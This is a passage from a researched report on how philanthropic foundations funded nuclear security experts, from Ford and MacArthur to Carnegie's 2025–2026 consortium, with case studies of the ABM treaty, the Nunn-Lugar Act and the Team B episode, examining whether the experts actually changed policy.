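Cornell never paid the yearly supplement. In 1983 Judith Reppy, a scholar in the program, discovered what Rhodes had promised. A vice-president, Robert Barker, then drafted a memo admitting that the university might be "delinquent" and had not looked for the extra endowment, but nothing came of it. The program got some office space and administrative help, both of which shrank over the years. One of its professors was still writing to the administration about the agreement in 2016.

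The wording of the agreement was partly at fault. It said the $30,000 should rise with inflation but also with the university's operating budget, which grew much faster than prices. Still, this ambiguity affected only how much Cornell owed on top of the $30,000. Even without any increase, 45 years of payments would have totaled $1.35 million, nearly twice the original endowment of $750,000.

The larger problem was that nobody had both the power and a reason to enforce the agreement. The program was part of Cornell, so its staff could complain to their employer but could hardly sue it. Ford might have demanded its money back, but Bundy left within months of the offer, the foundation's interests changed, and over time fewer of its staff would have known the agreement existed. Ford could perhaps have held back part of the capital until Cornell had paid the supplement for several years, or given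 the money to an independent trust.

Later donors had similar trouble. In 2002 MacArthur offered universities money to create posts for scientists working on security policy, on condition that the universities keep paying for the posts afterwards. Many used the grants for existing posts, though Cornell created a new one. Harvard's centre fared better than Cornell's program because the Belfer family, whose name it now bears, gave it a new endowment in 1997, which had little to do with Ford's terms.

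### The Koch money

While the older foundations were leaving, Charles and David Koch became a new kind of patron for the field. They ran one of the largest privately held companies in the United States, with interests in oil and mining, and gave heavily to libertarian causes. They distrusted military intervention abroad, and Charles had written in 1978 that foreign adventures and war did more than anything else to make government grow. Their foundations began giving to universities in 2005. Between 2015 and 2019 they spent about $25 million on centres for international security at universities including Notre Dame, Tufts and Texas A&M.

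Harvard and MIT accepted a joint grant of $3.7 million from the Charles Koch Foundation in 2017. Steven Miller, who ran Harvard's security program, argued that if its scholars refused the money, it would go to less competent or less scrupulous ones. When a colleague at Cornell suggested asking for Koch support, Reppy replied, in effect, "over my dead body". The Cornell program's steering committee agreed with her. Some members worried about the foundation's reputation for attaching political conditions to its gifts.

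Jeffrey Michaels and Matthew Ford, who study war and strategy, found that foundations' political interests were broadly balanced during the Cold War and just after it. They argue that over the past two decades, strategic studies in American universities has come to rely more on right-leaning donors because centrist and left-leaning foundations have become much less prominent. They see this as a threat to the field's health.

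Their finding covers all of strategic studies, which they define as the study of military force in general, and nuclear arms control is only a part of that field. Conservative donors are also not necessarily hawks. Koch money has gone largely to scholars who want the United States to fight fewer wars, and in 2019 the Koch foundation joined the liberal financier George Soros's foundation to start the Quincy Institute, a think tank with that aim. Nuclear policy specialists, meanwhile, still relied mainly on Carnegie and MacArthur, so they had more reason to worry about how few donors they had left than about conservative donors.

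### MacArthur's Big Bet

MacArthur had supported nuclear work through many small research grants and long-term support for universities. In 2015 it put about $100 million behind a single goal, getting countries to stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium and get rid of what they had. The foundation called this a Big Bet, its name for an ambitious, time-limited program. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* explains that the number of nuclear weapons had fallen from 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to nearly 16,000, but countries had not made similar cuts in the material from which they could build more.

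It also set 2025 as the deadline for making the world's nuclear treaties and norms more stable, and 2030 as the deadline for committing countries to a negotiated agreement on the material. ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020), an outside evaluation that MacArthur commissioned, explains the reasoning. Grantees would develop policy proposals, hold unofficial talks between rival countries and train more experts. Officials would then understand the problem better, relations would become steadier, and governments would eventually negotiate.

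Grantees could carry out the early steps in this chain themselves, but the later ones depended on presidents. Donald Trump won the 2016 election less than a year after the program was formally approved, and his administration withdrew from several of the agreements that MacArthur hoped to strengthen. In 2017 MacArthur put more money into defending existing treaties and norms, but according to ORS Impact, the foundation did not significantly change its methods or the results it expected.

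By June 2020 the program had made 228 grants to 88 organisations. ORS Impact found that grantees had produced many credible proposals and helped keep rival governments talking. It linked their work to specific decisions, including the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and research into whether American submarines could run on uranium unsuitable for bombs. It also found that the treaty system was considerably weaker than in 2015, and that a proposed global ban on producing bomb material had stalled. It saw no clear "line of sight" from the grants to the goals for 2025 and 2030.

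This was a judgement about one plan and its deadlines. The MacArthur Foundation warned that applying the evaluation to the nuclear field in general, or to the grantees' work, would be a misuse of it. ORS Impact offered several possible explanations for the lack of progress, including a hostile political climate, gaps in the plan's logic and insufficient data. Its staff also thanked the grantees for their patience with "the limits of our nuclear knowledge". ORS Impact suggested opportunities for further work, some of which would have required MacArthur to change its strategy. The foundation decided in late 2020 to leave the field.

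Valerie Chang, the managing director responsible for the program, gave the lack of a line of sight as the reason in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. That explains why MacArthur gave up the Big Bet, but not why it didn't try a more modest plan. One grantee's leader pointed to staff changes. MacArthur had a new president who was reviewing its priorities, its lead nuclear officer had left for another foundation, and nobody senior remained to argue for the program. If that is right, the end of MacArthur's program, somewhat like the start of Ford's, depended on the preferences of a few people at the top.

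MacArthur's exit also shows that funding does not simply rise and fall with the level of danger. Donors left in 1991 as the threat seemed to recede, but MacArthur left while arms agreements were collapsing, and it was making its final grants when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Three more years

MacArthur did not stop at once. It promised a final $30 million, which it called a capstone, and made the grants between 2021 and 2023. The MacArthur Foundation counts 52 of them. Its evaluators interviewed 68 people over 20 months and rated most of the work on a scale that ran from no progress through some and mixed progress to good progress. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) gives these results:

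| Purpose of the grants | Amount | Recipients | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge deterrence theory | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Keep core organisations going | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

The highest rating looks generous, because fewer than half of the ten core organisations had found any money to replace MacArthur's, though all had taken steps to raise some. Most still worried about whether they could carry on as before. A few grantees also told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because funding was scarce and working conditions were poor. MacArthur was paying to recruit new people, but its departure made it harder for their employers to keep them.

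MacArthur ended its nuclear program earlier than it originally intended. Its staff concluded that a foundation should plan the end of a program in detail from the start and be clear with grantees about it, a lesson that would have been useful at Hewlett too.

### The size of the gap

Estimates of how much of the field MacArthur had been funding range from about a third to nearly half. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur supplied about $15 million. Toma had access to the best data because she ran an association of peace and security funders. According to the grantee's leader, MacArthur itself estimated that it provided around 45 per cent of philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. The estimates probably differ because they include different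 grants and organisations.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on reducing catastrophic risks, expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear work, so Toma calculated that the field would be short by only about $5 million after 2023. She still predicted, with very high confidence, a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Some of MacArthur's grantees had few other major donors, and a new funder with different interests might not choose the same organisations. MacArthur's grants had also been large and generally flexible, and had lasted several years, which let organisations hire people and take risks.

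Toma wrote partly to persuade new donors to step in, so she had a reason to stress the danger. The capstone evaluation found worry and staff losses but did not count how many experts had left. Even before the exit, private funding was tiny compared with what it was meant to influence. Toma put the American government's yearly spending on nuclear weapons at $63.4 billion, more than 1,300 times the private funding.

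### Who pays now

Carnegie is once again the leading private donor in 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) describes the foundation as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, with about $180 million in grants since 1983. The 20 organisations in that January's round received between $300,000 and $800,000 each, with Princeton getting the most, followed by Harvard. But Carnegie's Avoiding Nuclear War program spent about $6 million a year in the 1980s, when a dollar bought two to three times as much, so Carnegie ranks first partly because other funders left.

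In April 2025 Carnegie announced a joint effort with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that the group would distribute $10.2 million over two years. Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation joined later. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* also mentions an anonymous donor, and explains that Carnegie coordinates the group while each funder makes its own grant decisions. Carl Robichaud, who directs Longview's nuclear program, previously led Carnegie's nuclear grantmaking for more than a decade.

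The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), 12 projects won a total of $5.44 million. Carnegie's list of grants shows that it paid about $3 million of this. That money is also included in Carnegie's $8.2 million, so the two announcements together represent less new money than their sum. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports more than $68 million in promising proposals, about 12 times what the consortium awarded. The consortium held a second call in May 2026.

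The new money also tends to go to newer subjects. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) describes seven grants announced in October 2025, all on how technologies such as artificial intelligence, cyber weapons and spacecraft affect nuclear risk. Longview also gives particular attention to the use of AI in nuclear forces. Ploughshares still funds more traditional work, including the Arms Control Association's research and its contacts with Congress, according to Ploughshares' *Our Grantees*.

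The federal government has not replaced the lost foundation money. In 2025 the Trump administration ended Minerva, a Pentagon program that typically gave university social scientists $15 million to $20 million a year, and dismissed most of the US Institute of Peace's staff.

Above all, MacArthur's former grantees have lost funding they could spend as they chose. The consortium's awards are for specific projects, such as the $600,000 MIT won to study whether inspectors could tell if a satellite carried a nuclear warhead.

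## Did foundation-funded experts change nuclear policy?

Foundations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nuclear expertise, largely in the hope of changing what governments do. The experts' access to officials is easy to show, but it doesn't prove they had influence. An official can listen to an expert and then do what he had planned anyway, or invite her because she already agrees with him.

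Showing that experts changed policy requires evidence that an idea came from them, that officials took it up, and that the outcome would otherwise have been different or come later. The last part is the hardest to show because nobody can observe what would have happened without the experts. Haas called the research techniques straightforward but painstaking. A researcher has to trace the experts' dealings with officials over time, identify credible alternative outcomes that their influence prevented, and test other explanations for what the officials did.

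The experts might have done the same work without a grant, since many had university salaries and some also had government contracts.

### Why give up a defence?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which barred both from building interceptors to defend their whole territory. Each could defend two sites, its capital and one launch area for long-range missiles, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. Governments rarely agree to leave most of their citizens undefended, so the treaty is a good place to look for the influence of an unusual idea.

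American scientists had argued that missile defences would fuel the arms race. If one country built enough interceptors to stop 100 warheads, its rival could restore its deterrent by adding 100 more, probably for less than the interceptors cost. Both countries would then have spent a lot of money without becoming safer.

They also argued that defences would make a crisis more dangerous. If each side has 1,000 warheads, interceptors that can stop 100 are almost useless against a full attack. But a country that strikes first and leaves its enemy with only 100 warheads might stop the entire retaliation. Each side would therefore have a reason to fire first if war seemed likely.

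The Americans reached this view independently and then set out to persuade the Soviets. In January 1964 Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann took a paper on missile defence and the arms race to a Pugwash conference in India, according to the notes to Adler's *The emergence of cooperation*. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, later complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke publicly or advised the government part-time on defence opposed such systems. The idea therefore almost certainly came from experts.

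### How the argument reached Moscow

The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first Pugwash conference in 1957. Ford supported the talks with Soviet scientists mainly through its grant to Doty's committee, which members usually called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. Two earlier chairmen had tried to organise such talks in 1961 and 1962, but the first US-Soviet meeting took place in June 1964, the year after Doty took over and Ford began to pay. Ford's money may have made the difference, although relations had also improved after the partial test ban treaty of 1963.

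According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the meeting lasted two weeks, was off the record and covered anti-missile systems. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured his academy's cooperation and remained Doty's main partner until he died in 1973. According to the American Academy's summary, the two sides met mostly through Pugwash between 1966 and late 1969, but the committee's files also include a record of a Moscow meeting in December 1967. The two sides met in Moscow again on 30 October 1969, less than three weeks before their governments opened the negotiations that produced the treaty.

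The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion program, with helping to persuade their government. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* argues at much greater length that scientists and peace campaigners affected Soviet policy. Rani, a researcher, tested Evangelista's account of the treaty in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and found good evidence that the Americans changed the mind of at least one important person.

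The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. In between, he attended informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who knew him before and after thought those meetings had persuaded him. The sources on his views don't all agree, but the Ford-funded meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took place at the right time to have been one of the meetings that persuaded him.

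The argument was more likely to persuade Soviet scientists in conversation than in American journals, where articles usually focused on what was good for the United States. In person, an American could explain why limits would suit the Soviet Union, listen to the objections, and try again a few months later. The Soviet scientists also got to know some of the Americans well enough to believe they were sincere.

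The evidence of influence inside the Soviet government is much weaker. Some of the Pugwash scientists, or their superiors, had connections to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin and to members of the commission on arms control, but there is very little direct evidence that they used these connections to argue against missile defences. Rani points out that Soviet policymaking was so secret that such conversations might have left no trace. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, also lists the fact that the conferences were private among the obstacles to studying them. This secrecy is a good reason not to dismiss Evangelista's account, but it is not evidence for it. Kubbig (1998), using sources that researchers had not evaluated systematically before, found that Pugwash mattered as a place to communicate but had clear limits.

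American officials also made the argument. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara presented it to Kosygin at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, and Kosygin rejected it. So three years after the Cambridge meeting, either the scientists had not convinced the prime minister or he did not want to admit to the Americans that he was convinced. The Soviet government later used the strategic argument in public and in private talks. Evangelista takes this as a sign that people worried about stability had explained it to the leaders. Rani thinks the leaders may simply have been using terms that the Americans would like.

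Adler puts more weight on the official route, in which the American government took the experts' theory into its negotiations with Moscow. He also discusses unofficial contacts, including Doty's group, so his account is compatible with Evangelista's. But the two accounts imply different things about Ford. If the official route mattered more, the experts were important mainly because they had convinced Washington, where many of them already had advisory posts. If Evangelista is right, private meetings of the kind Ford paid for were crucial.

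### What the Soviet leaders wanted

Soviet leaders had plenty of other reasons to sign, several of which Adler lists in his notes. They thought the Americans had a strong lead in the technology, and they saw that missiles with several warheads were about to change the competition. They also wanted formal equality with the United States, better relations with the West, and money for the civilian economy.

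Rani thinks Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted some arms control success, but doubts that they would have given up a defence they expected to work just to get one. If all their technical advisers had become pessimistic about interceptors, the two leaders gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty and would probably have signed it whatever the scientists said about stability. If the leaders still had hopes for the technology, as Evangelista believes, it is hard to see what besides the scientists' arguments would have persuaded them to limit it. Rani considers the two possibilities about equally likely.

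Yet Rani also calls the treaty a big win for unofficial diplomacy. One reader of the post objected that this fits poorly with the even odds. Rani told another reader that the discussions were not strictly necessary for the treaty, because Soviet negotiators might have accepted an American proposal without them, but guessed that this was unlikely.

The scientists invented the argument and persuaded at least one influential Russian, but Rani puts the chance that they changed the Soviet decision at no more than 50%. They probably had very little influence on the limits on offensive missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to at the same time. Those limits may have mattered more to the arms race.

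Ford began funding its university centres the year after the treaty, so that money could not have contributed to it. Only Ford's earlier grants, such as the one to Doty's committee, could have helped.

### Seismometers near a Soviet test site

After President Reagan proposed a new missile defence program in 1983, it was Soviet scientists who tried to convince Americans that missile defence was a mistake. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov led their committee, whose leading members included Andrei Kokoshin, a defence analyst at Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada. Von Hippel, who often worked with Velikhov, judged that the committee had a negligible direct effect on the American debate. He thought it had more effect in the Soviet Union, where it helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to plan cheap countermeasures instead of a rival space-based defence.

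These contacts also led to a project that the Reagan administration would not have started. American weapons laboratories had long claimed that the Soviets might conceal small underground nuclear tests, because the tests could look like earthquakes on seismic sensors outside the country. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. Less than two months later, American seismologists were taking readings in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) quotes Jane Wales, a former Carnegie program officer, as saying that Carnegie, MacArthur and the W. Alton Jones Foundation all supported the council's verification experiments.

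It is easier here than in the treaty case to argue that private experts did something that would not otherwise have happened. The Reagan administration had backed away from a complete test ban, and the Soviet foreign ministry had rejected an earlier version of the project. The stations' effect is less clear. Von Hippel thought they had a "rather big political impact", because they showed that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil before the two countries concluded their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But he had helped arrange the project. Gorbachev had also stopped Soviet testing the previous year, so he was already looking for ways to show that he was serious.

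### From the coup to the vote

The Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, is a better test of whether foundation-funded experts changed policy. The leading expert behind the Act, the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter, directed the centre Doty had founded and the Ford Foundation had endowed. Carnegie and MacArthur had supported the wider research program.

In August 1991, Soviet officials tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, and it was no longer clear who would control them. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest when another participant invited him to Moscow. He met Gorbachev and came home convinced that Washington had to help the Soviets keep control of their arsenal.

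Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House of Representatives, had already proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid. He and Nunn combined their plans in an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have paid for humanitarian aid, storing and dismantling weapons, converting arms factories to civilian work, and housing and retraining officers. Many in Congress saw the plan as charity for an old enemy, and the White House gave it little support. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the amendment on 13 November.

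Meanwhile, Soviet visitors were themselves asking for help. In late October Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its warheads safely. Kokoshin, who had worked with Velikhov's committee, was in Washington with a similar message.

At Harvard, Carter and his colleagues had just finished a study of how Soviet control over nuclear weapons could break down amid revolution, civil chaos or the secession of republics, letting weapons, material or experts fall into dangerous hands. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* recommended that the US government create an assistance program, but Carter recalled that the study did not yet have an audience.

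David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, found him one. On 19 November he brought Carter, a Harvard professor, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution to a meeting with Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. Carter presented the study, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill. Two days later he repeated the briefing over breakfast for 16 senators. It was convenient for Carnegie that Carter and the aides did this work, because the foundation would have owed tax if it had promoted the bill itself.

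The Senate approved $500 million by 86 votes to 8. One history dates the vote to 25 November, while Carter and Perry's memoir gives the 28th, which was Thanksgiving Day. President George H. W. Bush signed the Act on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

### What the briefing added

Soskis, a historian who reviewed this episode for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), noticed that it comes close to a controlled experiment. In mid-November, Congress would not accept a plan to help secure Soviet weapons. The Senate passed a similar plan 12 days later. In between, the senators heard Carter's analysis. Nunn and Lugar wrote that the colleagues who had listened to him agreed that hostility to aiding the Soviets "paled in comparison" with the danger. They called it the most abrupt change of opinion they had seen in the Senate.

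But Lugar's support had also made the proposal bipartisan, and he and Nunn had dropped several of the items that looked most like foreign aid, such as housing for Soviet officers. Carter and Perry admitted that some senators at the breakfast had reasons for supporting the bill besides nuclear danger, and Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining. With so few days between the two attempts, nobody can tell how many votes came from the briefing rather than from the new sponsor, the smaller package or the deals.

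The Soviet visitors are another possible explanation. Sara Kutchesfahani's *Politics and the Bomb*, originally a 2010 doctoral thesis, applied Haas's concept of an epistemic community to the Act. According to Soskis, who quotes the thesis at length, Kutchesfahani found that the Soviets did more than anyone else to give the key senators a sense of crisis. An American expert told her that "none of this would have happened without Russian involvement". Kutchesfahani also argued that the visitors helped turn the discussion from humanitarian aid to American security. Soskis was not convinced, because American researchers had been making the same case.

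The Soviet and American explanations partly overlap, because some of the Soviets who warned the senators belonged to a network that foundations had helped to build. Kutchesfahani counted experts from both countries as one community. Kokoshin had worked with American scientists for years, and his institute belonged to a research consortium that Carnegie supported.

Nunn already had the basic idea before he heard the briefing. He had proposed paying to store and dismantle Soviet weapons, and his staff were working on a similar scheme. A former member of Carter's team told Kutchesfahani that Nunn was looking for ways to act on his worries and found several in the Harvard study. The interviewee added that the team, which had the details, and the senators, who had the political skill, might never have come together without their existing relationships. Soskis could not establish how much of the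 study ended up in the law.

Carnegie Corporation of New York wrote in *Investments in Nuclear Security* that the study "in turn led to" the Act. That account leaves out Nunn's earlier attempt. Soskis quotes a more careful case study from Joel Fleishman's casebook on foundations, according to which drawing a straight line from the grants to the Act would be "a gross oversimplification".

It is also hard to tell how much the study depended on Carnegie and MacArthur. Soskis left open whether Harvard might have paid for some version of it anyway. The foundations' role in bringing people together is better documented. Carter and Perry had often met Nunn and Lugar at Carnegie-sponsored events, and one of Kutchesfahani's interviewees called Hamburg the "principal instigator" of the November meeting. That meeting cost very little to hold, and it worked because the foundations had spent years paying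 for earlier ones.

### What a few months were worth

Nunn might well have passed a similar bill later. He had the interest and the staff, he chaired the committee, and the Soviet Union's collapse would have made the danger more obvious to his colleagues. The next year Congress added money for converting arms factories, cleaning up the environment and housing displaced officers, all of which had been in the failed Nunn-Aspin plan. Soskis concluded that Nunn could perhaps have succeeded without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast.

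The experts' main effect was therefore probably to bring the law forward by some months. That mattered more than it would in most areas of policy. In November 1991 Congress was days away from its winter recess, and if the bill had failed, the United States would have had no such program when the Soviet Union broke up and left large nuclear arsenals in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia. Those governments had to decide whether to keep the weapons and how to guard them in the meantime. An American offer of help would have been less useful after they had decided.

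However, signing the law in December did not secure any warheads that month. In March 1992 Nunn, Lugar, Carter, Perry and Hamburg toured Russia and Ukraine, on a trip that Carnegie helped to pay for, and found that the new leaders still wanted to learn more about the program. The United States then needed years to carry it out. In 1994 it removed 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 bombs. All the strategic nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had gone to Russia by the end of 1996. A six-month delay might have done no visible harm, or somebody might have stolen a warhead in that time, and nobody knows how likely such a theft was.

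The program's totals are impressive. By Lugar's count, it had dismantled or eliminated the following by December 2009:

| Type of weapon or site | Number |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 7,514 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 768 |
| Launch sites for those missiles | 498 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 651 |
| Bombers | 155 |
| Nuclear submarines | 32 |
| Chemical weapons | 960 metric tons |

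These figures cover 18 years of federal spending, which Congress had to keep approving. Russia had also agreed by treaty to give up many of the weapons, so it might have dismantled some without American help, though perhaps more slowly and less safely. If the experts mainly got the law passed some months earlier, they deserve credit for only a small part of the total.

### Experts in office

Carter and Perry gained more direct influence over the program in 1993, when President Clinton appointed both to senior Pentagon posts. Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for Nunn-Lugar, and Perry became Secretary of Defense the following year.

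In 1991 Carter had to persuade senators who could have ignored him, but by 1993 he could give instructions. The Act's critics in the Pentagon now had to deal with two men who had helped create it. Haas expected experts to gain influence this way, by taking government jobs, and to use those jobs to pursue their own beliefs about a problem rather than just protect an agency's budget.

A donor's share of the credit is harder to work out for appointments than for ideas. Perry had held a senior Pentagon post in the 1970s and might have returned to government without foundation help. But grants supported his and Carter's research on the Soviet arsenal while Republicans held the White House, so they came into office knowing the subject, the senators and many of the Russians. Someone else might have run the program just as well, or an official who disliked it could have let it wither, since it had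 begun in Congress with little support from the president.

Rose Gottemoeller made a similar move. From 2006 to 2008 she directed the Moscow centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that Andrew Carnegie founded separately from the Carnegie Corporation. In 2009 President Obama made her an assistant secretary of state, and she became chief negotiator of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. The Carnegie Corporation counts the treaty among the think tank's greatest successes. But Obama wanted an agreement and the previous one was about to expire, so without her the United States would have sent someone else to negotiate. Her years in Moscow weren't the reason the treaty existed, though they may have made it better or quicker to finish.

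Others moved from government to the universities. Matthew Bunn worked at the White House before he joined the Harvard centre, where he devised a program to secure poorly guarded nuclear material in many countries. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, officials became much more willing to listen after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and the resulting initiative secured or removed more than four tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Like Carter, Bunn had a plan ready when a shock made officials want one, and he already knew how the White House worked.

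Influence through appointments is weaker evidence that the experts were right than influence through persuasion. Carter had to convince people from both parties who had their own reasons to doubt him to get the Act passed, but an expert in office can use his authority to carry out a favourite idea even if nobody outside his circle has examined it closely.

### The grants that led nowhere

People have more reason to remember the 1972 treaty and the Nunn-Lugar Act than a conference that produced no treaty or a briefing that the senators forgot. If researchers choose cases because they succeeded, they can learn how influence works but not how often it occurs. A reader of Rani's study who was writing a doctoral thesis on arms control agreements raised this problem.

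Rani replied that the aim was to find out how much unofficial diplomacy can achieve at its best. If a few big successes account for most of the benefit from policy work, as John Halstead of the charity Founders Pledge has argued, then studying the biggest ones makes sense. But a donor also needs to know how rare such successes are.

The calculation should also include the cost of the unsuccessful grants. Carnegie and MacArthur together had spent about $183 million on their nuclear and security programs by about 1991. Dividing that by 7,514 warheads, which gives about $24,000 each, would not show what the foundations paid per warhead, because taxpayers paid for the dismantling, Russia might have scrapped some of the warheads anyway, and much of the $183 million went to people who had nothing to do with the Act. A fairer estimate would multiply the value of having the law some months earlier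 by the chance that the grants were responsible, and then add whatever else the money achieved, but nobody has good figures for any of these.

The histories may also be too favorable to the experts, because many of their authors took part in the events they describe. Much of the record of Nunn-Lugar comes from Carter, Perry, Nunn, Lugar and Carnegie's staff. Von Hippel worked alongside the scientists he wrote about. Evangelista teaches at Cornell, where Ford and MacArthur supported the Peace Studies Program. These authors had access to information that outsiders lacked, and Nunn and Lugar's praise for Carter is persuasive partly because senators usually prefer to claim credit themselves. But few of these authors had much reason to look for projects that failed.

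Many efforts failed. Scientists had pressed for a complete ban on nuclear tests since the 1950s, but when governments signed one in 1996, the US Senate rejected it three years later. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian cooperation on nuclear weapons in the 1990s, examines three types of program that a similar network of scientists and strategists supported. Many of the initiatives looked promising but eventually faltered. Even the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted only until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

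Historians chose the 1972 treaty and Nunn-Lugar as examples when they already knew how both had turned out. MacArthur's Big Bet is a useful comparison because the foundation set its goals in advance. Its evaluators could not trace a path from the grants to those goals.

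## Why did critics on the right and the left distrust these experts?

The experts had far too much influence, according to their fiercest critics. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, wrote in his *Commentary* article *Team B* (1986) that scientists had dominated American nuclear strategy for almost a quarter of a century. The history of the 1972 treaty does not support so strong a claim. Pipes believed the scientists had used this power to make the United States trust an enemy that was preparing to win a nuclear war, while critics on the left believed they had used it to make a permanent arms race look responsible.

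### Mirror-imaging

According to Pipes, scientists had concluded that the only rational use of nuclear weapons was to deter, and they expected Soviet leaders to reach the same conclusion, much as Soviet physicists would get the same answer to an equation. Pipes called this mirror-imaging. He thought analysts should ask why a Communist leader with a different history would build a certain missile, rather than why they would build it themselves.

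Pipes thought the contrary evidence was easy to see. Soviet military journals published articles on how to win a nuclear war and little about arms control. The United States had stopped at about 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles in the 1960s, which let the Soviet Union catch up. By Pipes's count, the Soviets deployed eleven new strategic systems in the 1970s while the Americans deployed one.

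Pipes also rejected the usual account of the Pugwash meetings. Evangelista thinks American scientists changed Soviet minds there, but Pipes thought the Soviet participants told naive Americans what they wanted to hear. If Pipes was right, Ford's grants to Doty's committee helped Moscow mislead Washington. But his view doesn't explain the 1972 treaty well, because the Americans brought the argument against missile defences to those meetings, and the Soviet prime minister was still rejecting it three years later.

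### An experiment at the CIA

A board that advised President Ford on intelligence suspected that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, agreed to give outside experts the same secret data as the CIA's own analysts and compare the results. Three outside panels studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the panel on strategic objectives, which Pipes led. Its members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official at the arms control agency.

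Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed nuclear weapons could bring victory and rejected mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side should be able to destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. When the two teams met that November, the CIA sent junior analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to face Team B's generals and professors. Pipes recalled that one analyst sat with his mouth open, unable to answer a question. The agency then moved its official estimate toward Team B's view.

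The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* found that Pipes's panel had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions, but that its members represented only one segment of opinion. Pipes had accused the scientists of reaching their consensus by excluding people like Edward Teller, the physicist who wanted stronger weapons, but his own panel had much the same fault. The committee did not try to judge which team was right about the Soviet Union.

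Nitze later helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which, according to Powerbase's *Team B*, brought together neoconservatives and Republican conservatives, several of whom later worked for President Reagan. People connected with the committee warned of a "window of vulnerability", fearing that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles. The president would still have submarines and bombers, but these could not destroy the remaining Soviet missiles in their silos. He would have to either attack Soviet cities, knowing that American cities would be next, or give in.

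This argument used the arms controllers' own premise that exposed missiles invite attack. The best reply was that the submarines and bombers alone could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy. A Soviet leader would have had to bet his country that the president would not use them.

### What was in the Soviet files

In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) compared American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry. Accuracy in the table is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land, so a smaller number means greater accuracy.

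| | American estimate | Soviet papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first missiles with separately aimed warheads | 470 m, revised to about 400 m after Team B | 650–700 m |
| Accuracy of the improved versions | 220–280 m | 350–400 m |
| Pressure a missile silo could withstand, in pounds per square inch | 5,000 or more | 1,500 at most |
| Warheads on land-based missiles in the 1980s | about 10,000 by 1988 | 6,200–6,500 planned |

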